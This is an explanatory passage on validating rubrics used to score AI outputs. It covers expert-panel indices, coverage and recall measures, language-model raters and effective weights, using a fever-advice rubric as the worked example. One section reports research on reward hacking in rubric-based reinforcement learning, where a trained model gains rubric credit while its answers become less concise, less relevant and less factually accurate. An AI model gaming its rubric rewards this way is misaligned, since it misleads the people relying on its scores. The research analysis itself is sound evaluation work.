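Here I-CVI is the item CVI, *A* is the number of members who rate the item relevant, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that exactly *A* members would do so if each decided by tossing a coin. Researchers usually call kappa values above 0.74 excellent and values from 0.60 to 0.74 good. With ten raters the correction is small. For fluids, *p<sub>c</sub>* is 10/1,024 and kappa is 0.90, the same as the item CVI to two decimal places. For headings, kappa is 0.66.

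This standard is lenient with small panels. If three raters all call an item relevant, its kappa is exactly 1, although three raters flipping coins would all call it relevant one time in eight. An item that four of five raters call relevant has an item CVI of 0.80 and passes, whereas Lawshe's method would require all five. A paper that reports that "the panel approved every criterion" should therefore give the question the panel was asked, the panel size and the cut-off.

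### Two versions of the scale index

The scale CVI summarizes the whole rubric in one figure, but researchers compute it in two ways. One is the share of items that every panel member rates relevant (universal agreement), and the other is the average of the item CVIs. Polit and Beck, in *The content validity index* (2006), found nurse researchers using both, often without stating which. For the fever rubric, all ten members rate two of the five criteria relevant, so universal agreement gives 0.40. The average is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5, or 0.86. Common standards are 0.80 for universal agreement and 0.90 for the average, so the rubric fails both.

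The versions disagree because a single dissenter removes an item from the universal count but lowers the item's average only slightly. *Validation of the conceptual research utilization scale* reports nine experts' ratings of a five-item healthcare questionnaire. Universal agreement was 0.40, while the item values average 0.867 (the paper prints 0.844). Three items lacked universal agreement, two of them only because of one expert, who rated three of the five items irrelevant. Without that expert, universal agreement would double to 0.80, while the average would rise only to 0.925.

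Universal agreement also becomes less likely as the panel grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of rating a good criterion relevant, the chance that all members do so is 77% for a panel of five but only 60% for a panel of ten. The expected average is 0.95 for both panels. An author who wanted a higher figure could therefore report the average or recruit fewer people.

### Averages, and the people who disagree

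The CVI treats a 3 and a 4 as the same. Aiken's V, from 1980, uses the mean rating instead and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$V = \frac{\bar{x} - l}{h - l}$$

where *x̄* is the mean, *l* is the lowest possible rating and *h* is the highest. The mean for fluids is 3.5, so V is (3.5 - 1) / (4 - 1), or 0.83. As Kreitchmann and colleagues point out, the item CVI is what V becomes when there are only two possible ratings.

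V also has a chance-based cut-off. If ten raters picked each number from 1 to 4 at random, V would reach 0.70 about 6% of the time and 0.73 about 3% of the time, so a criterion needs 0.73 to pass at the 5% level, and fluids again passes. Penfield and Giacobbi (2004) prefer a confidence interval, which shows how much V might differ with another similar panel. Their method gives 95% intervals of about 0.66 to 0.93 for fluids and 0.49 to 0.81 for headings. The intervals overlap a good deal, so ten raters aren't really enough to rank the two criteria with confidence.

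Headings and tone have the same item CVI and the same V, but the panel is lukewarm about headings and divided on tone. Six members consider tone highly relevant, and three consider it completely irrelevant. Suppose those three are the emergency doctors, who have treated children whose parents waited too long because they had been reassured. Their V for tone is 0, while the other seven members' V is 0.95, so the overall V of 0.67 represents neither group. The confidence interval doesn't show the split either, because it depends only on the mean and the number of raters.

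Averages hide disagreement in curriculum studies too. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe how reviewers using Webb's method can match an average of six items to a standard while disagreeing about which six. An author can avoid this problem by publishing the full spread of ratings and comparing the groups on the panel. *Aiken's V Coefficient* applies a formal test of the difference between groups to research in sports science, and the test detected disagreements that nobody had noticed.

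Dissent isn't always informative, because some people rarely give a 4 and others give a 4 to almost everything. Kreitchmann and colleagues estimated how severe each rater was and how sharply the rater distinguished relevant items from irrelevant ones. They asked eight people with psychology doctorates and thirteen without psychology degrees to rate 120 items, 96 from a measure of conscientiousness and 24 from measures of other personality traits. The experts distinguished the items much better on average, with a discrimination of 2.91 against 1.73 for the laypeople, but four laypeople did better than the weakest expert.

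Scores adjusted for these differences explained 57% of the variation in whether an item had been written to measure conscientiousness, compared with 51% for V and 44% for the CVI. Five fever criteria are far too few to estimate how severely each expert rates, but a benchmark with thousands of criteria could have enough. The method also lets each expert rate only a subset of the criteria, which matters when the experts are busy doctors.

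Choosing the experts is harder than deciding how many to include. The fever panel needs doctors because most parents don't know every danger sign, and it needs parents because they know what they have in the cupboard, which a doctor may not think to ask about. Under Lawshe's rule, two parents can't keep a criterion that the other eight members consider unnecessary, so they have little influence. Separate panels for doctors and parents, each with its own results, would at least show the author which criteria the parents wanted.

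### Matching criteria to the blueprint

A criterion can be relevant in general but sit under the wrong part of the blueprint. To detect this, Richard Rovinelli and Ronald Hambleton devised an index of item-objective congruence in 1976. Members rate each item against every objective, giving +1 if it clearly measures the objective, 0 if they are unsure and -1 if it clearly doesn't. For an item meant to measure objective *k*, the index is

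$$I_k = \frac{m}{2(m - 1)} \left( \bar{x}_k - \bar{x} \right)$$

where *m* is the number of objectives, *x̄<sub>k</sub>* is the mean rating against objective *k* and *x̄* is the mean rating over all the objectives. It runs from -1 to 1. There is no table of critical values. A developer can write down the worst set of ratings they would accept and use its index as the cut-off, which often comes to about 0.7 or 0.75.

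The fever blueprint has four parts, so *m* is 4. If every member rates the headings criterion +1 for presentation and -1 for the other three parts, the overall mean is -0.5. The presentation mean is 1.5 higher, so the index is 4/6 × 1.5, or 1. A trivial criterion like this can get a perfect score because the index reflects only whether a criterion measures its own part of the blueprint and no other.

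A useful criterion can score low on the index. Suppose the author adds "tells the parent when to check the child again overnight", and everyone rates it +1 for practical use and urgent care and -1 for the other two parts. The overall mean is 0 and the index is 4/6 × 1, or 0.67, just below a cut-off of 0.7. The index gives a lower score to any item that serves two objectives, which makes sense in a school test that reports a separate score for each objective. In a rubric with one total, it would mostly lower the scores of criteria that reflect how parents actually care for a child.

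Another problem, Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn, is that members who are told which part a criterion is meant to measure may rate it more favourably than they really see it, to please the researchers. A matching task partly avoids this by showing members the criterion and letting them choose the part. The education researcher James Popham suggested accepting an item if seven experts out of ten match it to its objective. Experts can also rate how similar the criteria are without seeing the blueprint. Criteria from the same part should then cluster, but a rubric with 40 criteria has 780 pairs, and few paediatricians would agree to rate that many.

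### A better-rated rubric with the same gaps

If the fever rubric's author follows Lawshe's rule strictly, only two criteria remain, urgent signs and dosing, worth three points each. The tidy answer then scores 3 out of 6 and the blunt answer scores 6 out of 6. The panel has removed the presentation points that caused the original tie, which makes the rubric a better measure of safety.

Panel members rate only the criteria already in the rubric, so their ratings don't show what it omits. The blunt answer now has a perfect score, even though it doesn't include a question about how long the child has been ill. The rubric also has no criterion for whether a family without scales can work out the dose. Both criteria are missing because nobody wrote them down, not because the panel rejected them. An expert may mention an omission in the comments, but none of the indices include comments.

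The scale index can rise even when coverage gets worse. Cutting the original five criteria to two raises the average item CVI from 0.86 to 1.0 and universal agreement from 0.40 to 1.0. Practical use still has no criteria, but anyone who read only those figures would conclude that the rubric now covers its construct almost perfectly.

### Panels made of language models

Paying ten experts to rate every criterion is expensive when a benchmark has a separate rubric for each prompt, since it may have tens of thousands of criteria. A language model could rate them all in an afternoon. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* compared eleven models with psychology students and academic experts as raters of questionnaire items. The researchers queried each model repeatedly and treated its answers as a panel. They also included control items from outside the construct to check accuracy as well as agreement.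 Four of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) gave almost perfectly consistent ratings across queries and identified the irrelevant items better than the human panels did.

This is good evidence that models can remove obvious mistakes, and the models tested are now about a year old. But the control items were conceptually distant from the construct, as noted in the study. In the fever rubric, a distant item might be "recommends a good family car". A harder item to reject would be "explains how to bring the temperature back to normal". It sounds medical and caring, but the aim in paediatric guidance is generally to make the child comfortable rather than to reach a particular temperature. A poor rubric is much more likely to contain criteria like the second one.

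In psychology, *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey et al., 2019) gives standards for judging how closely items match the definition of their own construct and how clearly they differ from related ones. A panel rating criteria for fever advice could compare each criterion with definitions of safety, thoroughness and friendliness. If "has a kind tone" fits friendliness much better than safety, it probably belongs in another rubric. Models that did well on this harder task would be more convincing raters than models that can reject an obviously irrelevant criterion, such as one about the family car.

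*AI-Augmented Content Validation in Behavioral Research* (Pillet, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents RATER, a free system that makes such comparisons. It checks whether items fit their construct, stay distinct from other constructs, and together cover the whole construct. Its models draw on psychometric scales from 2,443 journal articles, and six studies support its accuracy. It is less clear how useful RATER is for rubrics, because a questionnaire item such as "I finish what I start" differs greatly from a rule for scoring medical advice. Published scales are also an imperfect guide. Colquitt and colleagues cite several reviews that criticize how poorly scales in organizational research reflect their constructs.

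Some developers use agreement among models to screen rubrics. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, three human experts and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled the same 4,052 pairings of a criterion with a report. The models were unanimous on 3,436 pairings, and the experts were also unanimous on 83.4% of those. The experts were unanimous on only 39.8% of the pairings where the models split. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a criterion is unclear or hard to apply.

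Like other evidence of reliability, agreement among models doesn't show whether a criterion is relevant. The models were also unanimous on 569 pairings on which the experts disagreed, so a panel of models can hide the disagreements an author most needs to know about.

### Whether ten personas are ten raters

A cheaper way to build a panel is to give one model several roles, such as a paediatrician, a pharmacist and a parent. The roles may well produce different comments. For example, only the pharmacist might mention a drug interaction. Counting their votes is harder to justify, because every cut-off based on coin tosses assumes that the members vote independently, and roles played by the same model may not.

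Suppose that half the time all ten personas repeat the model's underlying opinion, and otherwise they vote independently. If that opinion and the independent votes are all coin tosses, nine or more personas will vote "essential" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.011, or about 26%. For ten independent raters, the probability would be about 1%. More personas wouldn't help much, since even a thousand would all vote "essential" by repetition a quarter of the time. Repeated queries to one model have the same problem. The evidence that the models in *Are LLMs better expert judges?* are right comes from the control items, since near-perfect agreement only shows that each model is consistent.

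Aich and colleagues use five personas written by one model and count any content validity ratio (CVR) above 0 as endorsement. A criterion therefore needs only three votes, whereas Lawshe's method would require all five. This threshold may be adequate for comparing rubrics with one another, but it isn't a test of statistical significance.

Human experts aren't fully independent either. Paediatricians read the same guidelines, and ten from one hospital may share its habits. Models from different companies may differ more than personas of one model, though they learn from much of the same text. How often raters make the same mistake is what matters. An author can measure this by including near-miss control items and checking whether the raters all accept the same wrong ones.

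The author can also compare a persona with the people it is meant to represent. If the parent persona's ratings of 50 criteria are no closer to real parents' ratings than the paediatrician persona's are, the parent label has added only another vote.

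## Measuring what a rubric leaves out

Panel members can rate only the criteria they are given, so finding an omission depends on another source of requirements. A rubric's author can compare the rubric with its blueprint or with a reference rubric that experts wrote for the same task. The author can also look for outputs that pass the rubric but that informed readers reject.

### Checking against the blueprint

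The simplest check, which needs no statistics, is to compare the rubric with the task's requirements. Aich and colleagues tell annotators to list the core requirements, such as required content and format, and then look for a criterion that covers each one. A vague criterion still counts as coverage, because vagueness is a separate fault. In one of their examples, the task is to write a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric gives ten points for professional tone and five for grammar and spelling, but has no criterion for the length or the subject line.

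A rubric's coverage is the share of requirements that have a criterion. The fever blueprint lists twelve requirements, from danger signs to plain words, and the rubric covers five of them, or 42%. The count depends on how generously the criteria are read. The blueprint lists the spacing of doses separately from the doses, but a lenient reader might count it under the "safe dosing" criterion, which would raise coverage to 50%.

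Coverage ignores points, so it can't show whether the rubric's proportions are right. For that, Aich and colleagues use a measure they call representativeness:

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD} \qquad \text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j W_j \log_2 \frac{W_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_j A_j \log_2 \frac{A_j}{M_j}$$

*W<sub>j</sub>* is the blueprint share of part *j*, *A<sub>j</sub>* is its share of the rubric's points, and *M<sub>j</sub>* is the average of the two. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets of shares differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no part has a nonzero share in both. A part with no points adds 0 to the second sum.

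| Part | Blueprint share | Rubric share | Average | Added to JSD | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 1 of 2 |
| Safe treatment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 2 of 4 |
| Practical use by the family | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 of 3 |
| Presentation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 5 of 12 |

Representativeness is 1 - 0.148, or about 0.85. The rubric gets this high score even though it has no criteria for whether a family can use the advice.

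The score is high because a part with no criteria adds only half its blueprint share to the divergence, so omitting a part worth 20% lowers the score by 0.10. A rubric that omitted urgent care and kept the other parts in proportion would still get 0.76. The score also doesn't distinguish between faults. A rubric that covered all four parts but swapped the shares of urgent care and presentation would get 0.86, almost the same as the existing rubric. Like Porter's alignment index, which gives the existing rubric 0.70, the score is useful mainly for comparisons.

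Aich and colleagues' method of calculating the rubric's shares can make a gap even harder to see. Their five personas rate every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3, and these ratings determine how much a criterion's points count towards each objective. Suppose the personas rate the dosing and fluids criteria 3 for safe treatment and also 1 for practical use, because families give the medicine and drinks. If they rate every other criterion 3 for its own objective and 0 for the others, representativeness rises to 0.95, although nobody has added a criterion.

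An author should therefore report the coverage of each part and set a minimum for it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond summarize experts' judgments by content area and thinking level for a similar purpose. In their invented example of a maths test, at least 70% of the experts agree with the test's plan on an average of 83% of the items, but on only 63% of the items that call for analysis, synthesis or evaluation.

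### A map of the criteria

A part-by-part report will be poor if the blueprint's author divided the construct badly. Sireci and Geisinger (1995), in *Using Subject-Matter Experts to Assess Content Representation*, tested a way to find out how experts themselves divide a construct. Two groups of 15 experts rated how similar each pair of test items was before rating how relevant the items were to the areas in the blueprint. The tests were the auditing section of the US accountancy exam and a national social studies test, according to an earlier version of the paper (Sireci and Geisinger, 1993).

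The researchers analysed the similarity ratings with multidimensional scaling, which places each item as a point on a map so that similar items are close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Someone then has to work out what the map's dimensions mean. Some dimensions in the experts' maps matched the blueprint and others didn't, although all were relevant to the subject. Similarity and relevance ratings together gave more information about the content than either alone.

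Experts rating fever criteria, for example, might separate advice for the next hour from advice for the next few days. The blueprint doesn't make this distinction, so its author might never notice that nearly every criterion concerns the next hour.

A gap appears on the map only as an empty space, which is easy to overlook. An author could make it easier to see by adding a one-line description of each blueprint part to the list before the experts rate it. The five fever criteria and four descriptions would make 36 pairs, which is a manageable number. The description of practical use would probably have no criterion near it.

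### Comparing with a reference rubric

AI researchers seldom have a blueprint, but many have a rubric that experts wrote for the same task. They treat it as the reference and report two figures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference criteria that the new rubric matches}}{\text{all reference criteria}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{new criteria that match the reference rubric}}{\text{all new criteria}}$$

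Suppose some paediatricians write eight criteria for fever advice. The existing rubric has five criteria, and four of them match the paediatricians' criteria, while the one on headings matches none. Recall is 4/8, or 0.5, and precision is 4/5, or 0.8. Low recall indicates omissions, and low precision indicates criteria the experts didn't ask for. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.62 here.

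Both figures depend on what counts as a match. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) count a reference criterion as missed if no criterion in the new rubric reaches a set similarity threshold. They also have a language model score the similarity of each pair of reference and new criteria from 0 to 9, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) explains. Recall is the average of each reference criterion's best score, divided by 9. A rubric that loosely matches every reference criterion, scoring 6 on each, therefore gets the same recall (0.67) as one that matches two-thirds of them perfectly and scores 0 on the rest.

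*FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of financial research, uses a much stricter rule. A generated criterion counts as a match only if it also has the value the expert expected, such as the right revenue figure. By this rule, rubrics generated directly by a model covered 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% of the expert criteria on three benchmarks. They may have covered many more of the topics, since a criterion with the right topic and the wrong number counts as a miss.

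Some researchers compare scores instead of criteria. For example, Dhole and Agichtein test whether a rubric's scores distinguish physicians' answers from poor ones. A model wrote the poor answers by following an expert rubric for an unrelated question. A rubric with gaps can easily pass this test, because an answer to a different question will fail most of the criteria the rubric does have.

### A large pool and a short list

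When a language model writes a rubric, a requirement can be missing because the model never generated it or because someone dropped it while shortening the list. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured these two losses separately.

The researchers took 20 legal due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In due diligence, lawyers search documents for problems before a client buys a company or signs a contract. Each task has an instruction, a set of documents and a reference rubric written by senior practitioners. They used 16 tasks to develop their method and held out four to test it. The held-out tasks each had 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 reference criteria. Some criteria were very specific, such as one requiring the executive summary to state a total contract value of $43.2 million.

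GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, generated candidate criteria in five ways. It read the task and documents freely in four separate runs. It also went through the contract provisions, followed named people and companies across documents, and checked whether the analysis would need to reflect each stated fact. Finally, it restored details that existing candidates had lost, such as amounts and dates.

After duplicates were removed, each task had a pool of 336 to 478 candidates, five to eight times as many as its reference rubric contained. The pools' average recall was 0.876.

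Few people would want a rubric with 400 criteria, so the researchers ranked the candidates by their average similarity to the five others most like them, on the theory that a requirement the model produces repeatedly is worth keeping. This ranking did not use the reference rubric. For comparison, they also selected candidates using the reference rubric, each time taking the one that added coverage of the most reference criteria.

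| Candidates kept | Recall with automatic ranking | Recall when choosing by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

Sixty well-chosen candidates could match everything the whole pool matched, but the 60 highest-ranked candidates covered barely a third of the reference rubric. The last column isn't a practical method because it requires the reference rubric, and anyone who has that rubric can use it directly.

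The ranking favours criteria that are repeated in the pool. Suppose a pool of criteria about fever has 30 slightly different ones about fluids and one about whether the family has a dosing syringe. The fluids criteria would rank near the top, although one of them would be enough, and the syringe criterion would rank near the bottom. Dropping the lowest-ranked 30% of candidates still raised F1 by 0.066, whereas having the language model prune the pool lowered it by 0.098.

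The researchers also had the same model write a rubric in a single call. That rubric's recall averaged 0.782 across three task families, compared with 0.872 for the pools. Much of the difference came from the governance review, where the single call scored 0.661 and the pool 0.864. In vendor due diligence, the two were almost equal, at 0.849 and 0.863.

This baseline is stronger than the paper suggests, because the single call had higher recall than even 200 ranked candidates. The paper doesn't report the length of the single-call rubrics, but unless they were extremely long, a developer who needs a usable rubric would do better with one call than with the ranked pool.

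Karkehabadi and colleagues define precision but report no figure for it, only the changes in F1. Their closest results are from one development task, where 22% to 40% of each search's output was relevant to the reference rubric. If the test tasks were similar, most of each pool consisted of things the experts hadn't asked for.

### What the recall figures assume

GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched, and nobody checked its decisions. It compared each reference criterion with the six most similar candidates, which gave it six chances to accept a false match. If it wrongly accepted 5% of them, independently, a missing criterion would look covered 26% of the time, and a true recall of 0.83 would be measured as about 0.88. Overlooked matches would lower the measured recall. Only human checks of a sample could show how large either error is.

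Four tasks are also very few, and two of them are industry summaries. The paper's margins of error, about 0.02 to 0.04, reflect variation among the criteria within these tasks, so they don't indicate how the method would do on other tasks. The gap between the pool and the short list appeared in every task, so its existence is more certain than its exact size. The top 60 covered at most 0.373 of the reference rubric, while the pools covered at least 0.863.

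A more basic problem is that recall is measured against the reference rubric as if that rubric were complete. If the paediatricians forgot about families without scales, adding a criterion for those families to a new rubric does not raise its recall and lowers its precision.

Expert rubrics have faults. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) excluded the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because its expert rubrics had vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. It also found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, didn't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. Perhaps the experts left important things out of their answers, or perhaps the rubrics demand more than a good answer needs, but recall against those rubrics would be the same either way.

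An author can test the reference rubric by asking a panel to rate the unmatched candidates without knowing their source. Any that the panel considers essential are probably omissions from the reference. This takes less work than rating the whole pool and makes low precision much easier to interpret.

### Outputs that pass but shouldn't

An author with no reference rubric can start from the outputs. For the fever rubric, the author would show the highest-scoring answers to paediatricians and parents who haven't seen the criteria and ask what is wrong with the answers. The author then has to sort the complaints, because some may result from a judge's scoring mistake, a criterion worth too few points, or a reader who has a different construct in mind. A complaint reveals an omission only if it concerns a part of the construct that no criterion covers.

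A small sample is only weak evidence that high-scoring answers are acceptable. If the readers accept all of 30 randomly chosen high-scoring answers, the share of unacceptable answers among all high-scoring ones could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards can produce many such answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

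On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics have too few criteria that forbid something or check whether statements are true. In a sample of 500 prompts, such criteria carried only 8.6% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2%. The fever rubric has a similar weakness, since an answer could meet all five criteria and still tell the parent that a fever always passes by itself.

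The readers in this experiment were models. The researchers compared the models' decisions on single criteria with those of medical experts, but doctors might not share the models' overall preferences, particularly the strong preference for shorter answers.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for differences between outputs that the rubric doesn't register. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers, so its totals won't update when the data change. A rubric that checks only the column's name and the sums gives both the same score. The tie between the tidy and blunt fever answers is a similar warning, although the points were partly at fault there.

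On 259 spreadsheet tasks, rubrics from this method passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original file. Comparing attempts can't account for the whole difference, because the method's first drafts also drew on the reference solution, and most of those drafts were never repaired.

Tkachenko and colleagues generate answers designed to test the rubric. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer model, which sees only the prompt and the answer, then lists what is still missing. In another step, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose flaws the rubric might miss. The researchers rank other models' answers with each version of the rubric and compare each ranking with an expert rubric's, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement.

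| After this step | Average correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Adding criteria from rejected drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Checking the prompt's explicit requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probing with bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Probing with answers that meet every criterion | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Checking the prompt's explicit requirements did not change the average, while the bad answers improved it the most. This suggests that the draft rubrics already covered most of what the prompts asked for but lacked their unstated requirements. The final correlation is still weak, so a rubric that has been through every step may rank answers quite differently from an expert's rubric.

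Many organizations already have readers' objections in comments on old drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) have a model use a rubric to predict what an expert wrote about a passage. If the model fails to predict a comment, the rubric may be missing a criterion, which another model then adds. Over nine tasks, the average match between predicted and actual comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 with no rubric to 4.66 with a first rubric and 4.93 after revision.

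Seven of those tasks used comments constructed from existing benchmarks. For real reviews of research proposals, the match rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, so the rubric did not account for most of what the reviewers wrote. Some of the mismatch may not be due to omissions from the rubric, since predicting a reviewer's objection can require knowing the field as well as the criteria.

### When to stop collecting criteria

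Every new reader may add a criterion, so a rubric's author needs a rule for when to stop consulting readers. Qualitative researchers often use saturation, which means they collect ideas until new contributors add none. Aich and colleagues used a version of it to build their list of rubric faults. Their experts worked through 85 rubrics in four rounds and stopped when they agreed that they were finding no new kinds of fault.

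Saturation works well if every requirement has a reasonable chance of occurring to each contributor. Suppose each paediatrician has a 50% chance of mentioning a certain danger sign. After five of them, the chance that nobody has mentioned it is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. But if no paediatrician thinks of the requirement to cover families without scales, it will still be missing after five hundred of them. The list will have stopped growing long before then and will look complete. Adding five parents who each have a 30% chance of mentioning the requirement would reduce the chance of missing it to about 17%.

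The due-diligence study shows the same pattern with a language model. Adding a new kind of search, such as going through the contract provisions, raised recall by 0.06 to 0.10, while generating more candidates along existing lines raised it by at most 0.015. That small gain alone would have made the list look nearly complete when it was not.

Overlap between contributors can mislead in the same way. On the two tasks where Karkehabadi and colleagues could combine the outputs, the single call had a recall of 0.829, the pool 0.895 and the two together 0.934. The pool therefore contained about 95% of the reference criteria that the single call had found, but only about 61% of those it had missed. A rubric author who checked the pool against the single call's rubric would overestimate the pool's completeness. The same model produced both, which probably explains part of the overlap, though some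 criteria may be hard for anyone to think of.

Attempts from several models can reveal rubric problems that one model's attempts miss. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired a set of 259 rubrics after looking at a single model's attempts, then repaired the same set again using attempts from three models, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. Each round changed about 30 rubrics, but only nine rubrics were changed in both rounds. The three models' attempts led to repairs on 20 tasks where the single model's attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. In 11 of the 19 cases, the reference solution was wrong. At least one repair went wrong by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

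A rubric's author should choose contributors who differ from one another and count separately what each group adds. After ten paediatricians, a night pharmacist or a parent who reads little English is likely to add more than an eleventh paediatrician. The author should keep counting after contributors have seen real answers, because people's criteria change once they have something to judge, an effect called criteria drift.

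## Weights, and tests with planted faults

A rubric can contain every requirement in its blueprint and still misrepresent the construct, because the points determine what the score mostly measures. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. The rubric gives the right city the same credit as each minor touch, such as a heading or a friendly closing. A wrong answer with both therefore scores higher than a plain "Paris".

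Overlapping criteria can cause the same problem. In another of their examples, three criteria all reward making a recommendation, so an answer that makes one outscores a more informative answer that explains both benefits and drawbacks. If the fever rubric had separate one-point criteria for "advises fluids" and "tells the parent to offer drinks", advice about fluids would be worth two points, although neither criterion has a large weight.

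### Points on paper and points that count

A criterion's nominal weight is the number of points the rubric's author assigns to it. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in scores that comes from it. The two can differ greatly, because a criterion that every output meets adds the same points to every score and so has an effective weight of zero, however many points it is worth.

Psychometricians measure differences between scores by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, gives a formula for the parts of a test, and for a rubric's criteria it becomes

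$$\text{effective weight of criterion } j = \frac{w_j \, \text{Cov}(c_j, S)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

Here *S* is the total score in points, and the covariance in the numerator measures how criterion *j* varies with the total. The effective weights add up to 1. If the criteria are unrelated, the numerator is *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>2</sup>*p<sub>j</sub>*(1 - *p<sub>j</sub>*), where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of outputs that meet criterion *j*.

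Suppose a developer uses the fever rubric to compare recent chatbots. All their answers list the urgent signs and most get the dose right, but only half have headings and only half sound kind.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Answers that meet it | Variance it adds | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent signs | 30% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Safe dosing | 30% | 90% | 0.81 | 37.7% |
| Fluids | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 4.2% |
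| Headings | 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 46.5% |
| Kind tone | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 11.6% |

Presentation has 30% of the points but accounts for 58% of the differences between answers. A leaderboard based on these scores would mostly rank chatbots by politeness and formatting, even though medical content has most of the points.

The example treats the criteria as unrelated. In practice, chatbots that use headings may also tend to sound kind, in which case the two criteria share part of the variance. Brennan's formula assigns half of the shared part to each. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proves that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated, so the effective weights for a real rubric depend partly on a convention for dividing shared variance.

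Some of the variance is error. In an exam invented by Brennan, 100 multiple-choice questions carry 60% of the points and four written questions carry the other 40%. The multiple-choice questions account for 58% of the real differences between candidates, but the written questions account for 68% of the error. A rubric criterion that the judge applies inconsistently could similarly account for a larger share of the error than of the points.

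An effective weight of zero isn't a reason to delete a criterion, since the next chatbot might leave out the urgent signs. The weight depends on both the rubric and the outputs being scored, so a developer has to recalculate it whenever the outputs change.

### Where an 18-point lead came from

Effective weights can make it easy to misread a large difference in scores. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores of 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' essays averaged 53.44, a gap of 18.35.

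| Criterion | Points available | Students' mean | Models' mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard-language norms | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | -1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | -3.06 |

Spelling norms and register carry 15% of the rubric's points but account for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the gap between students and models. An essay gets all ten spelling points if errors affect fewer than 1% of its words, and all 72 ratings of the models' essays gave the full ten. The spelling criterion therefore separates students from models very well, but a developer choosing among the four models could use only the other 90 points to tell them apart.

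When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the models' lead over the students grew to about 21 points, because the models also led on most of the five-point criteria for argument and organization. If the other criteria kept their proportions, creative content would need about 44% of the points, instead of 10%, for the two groups to tie. The scores on individual criteria matter because a higher total is not evidence that the models wrote more creatively or in more natural Korean.

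Even the students' lead on creativity is uncertain. Agreement among the three readers, calculated for their averaged scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. There were only six student essays, far too few to represent students in general.

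The readers also chose the weights. The official Korean framework they started from gives expression 10 of its 45 points, but their rubric gives it 50 of 100. Half the score seems high for a test of argument, though it might suit a test of polished writing.

### When different weights change the result

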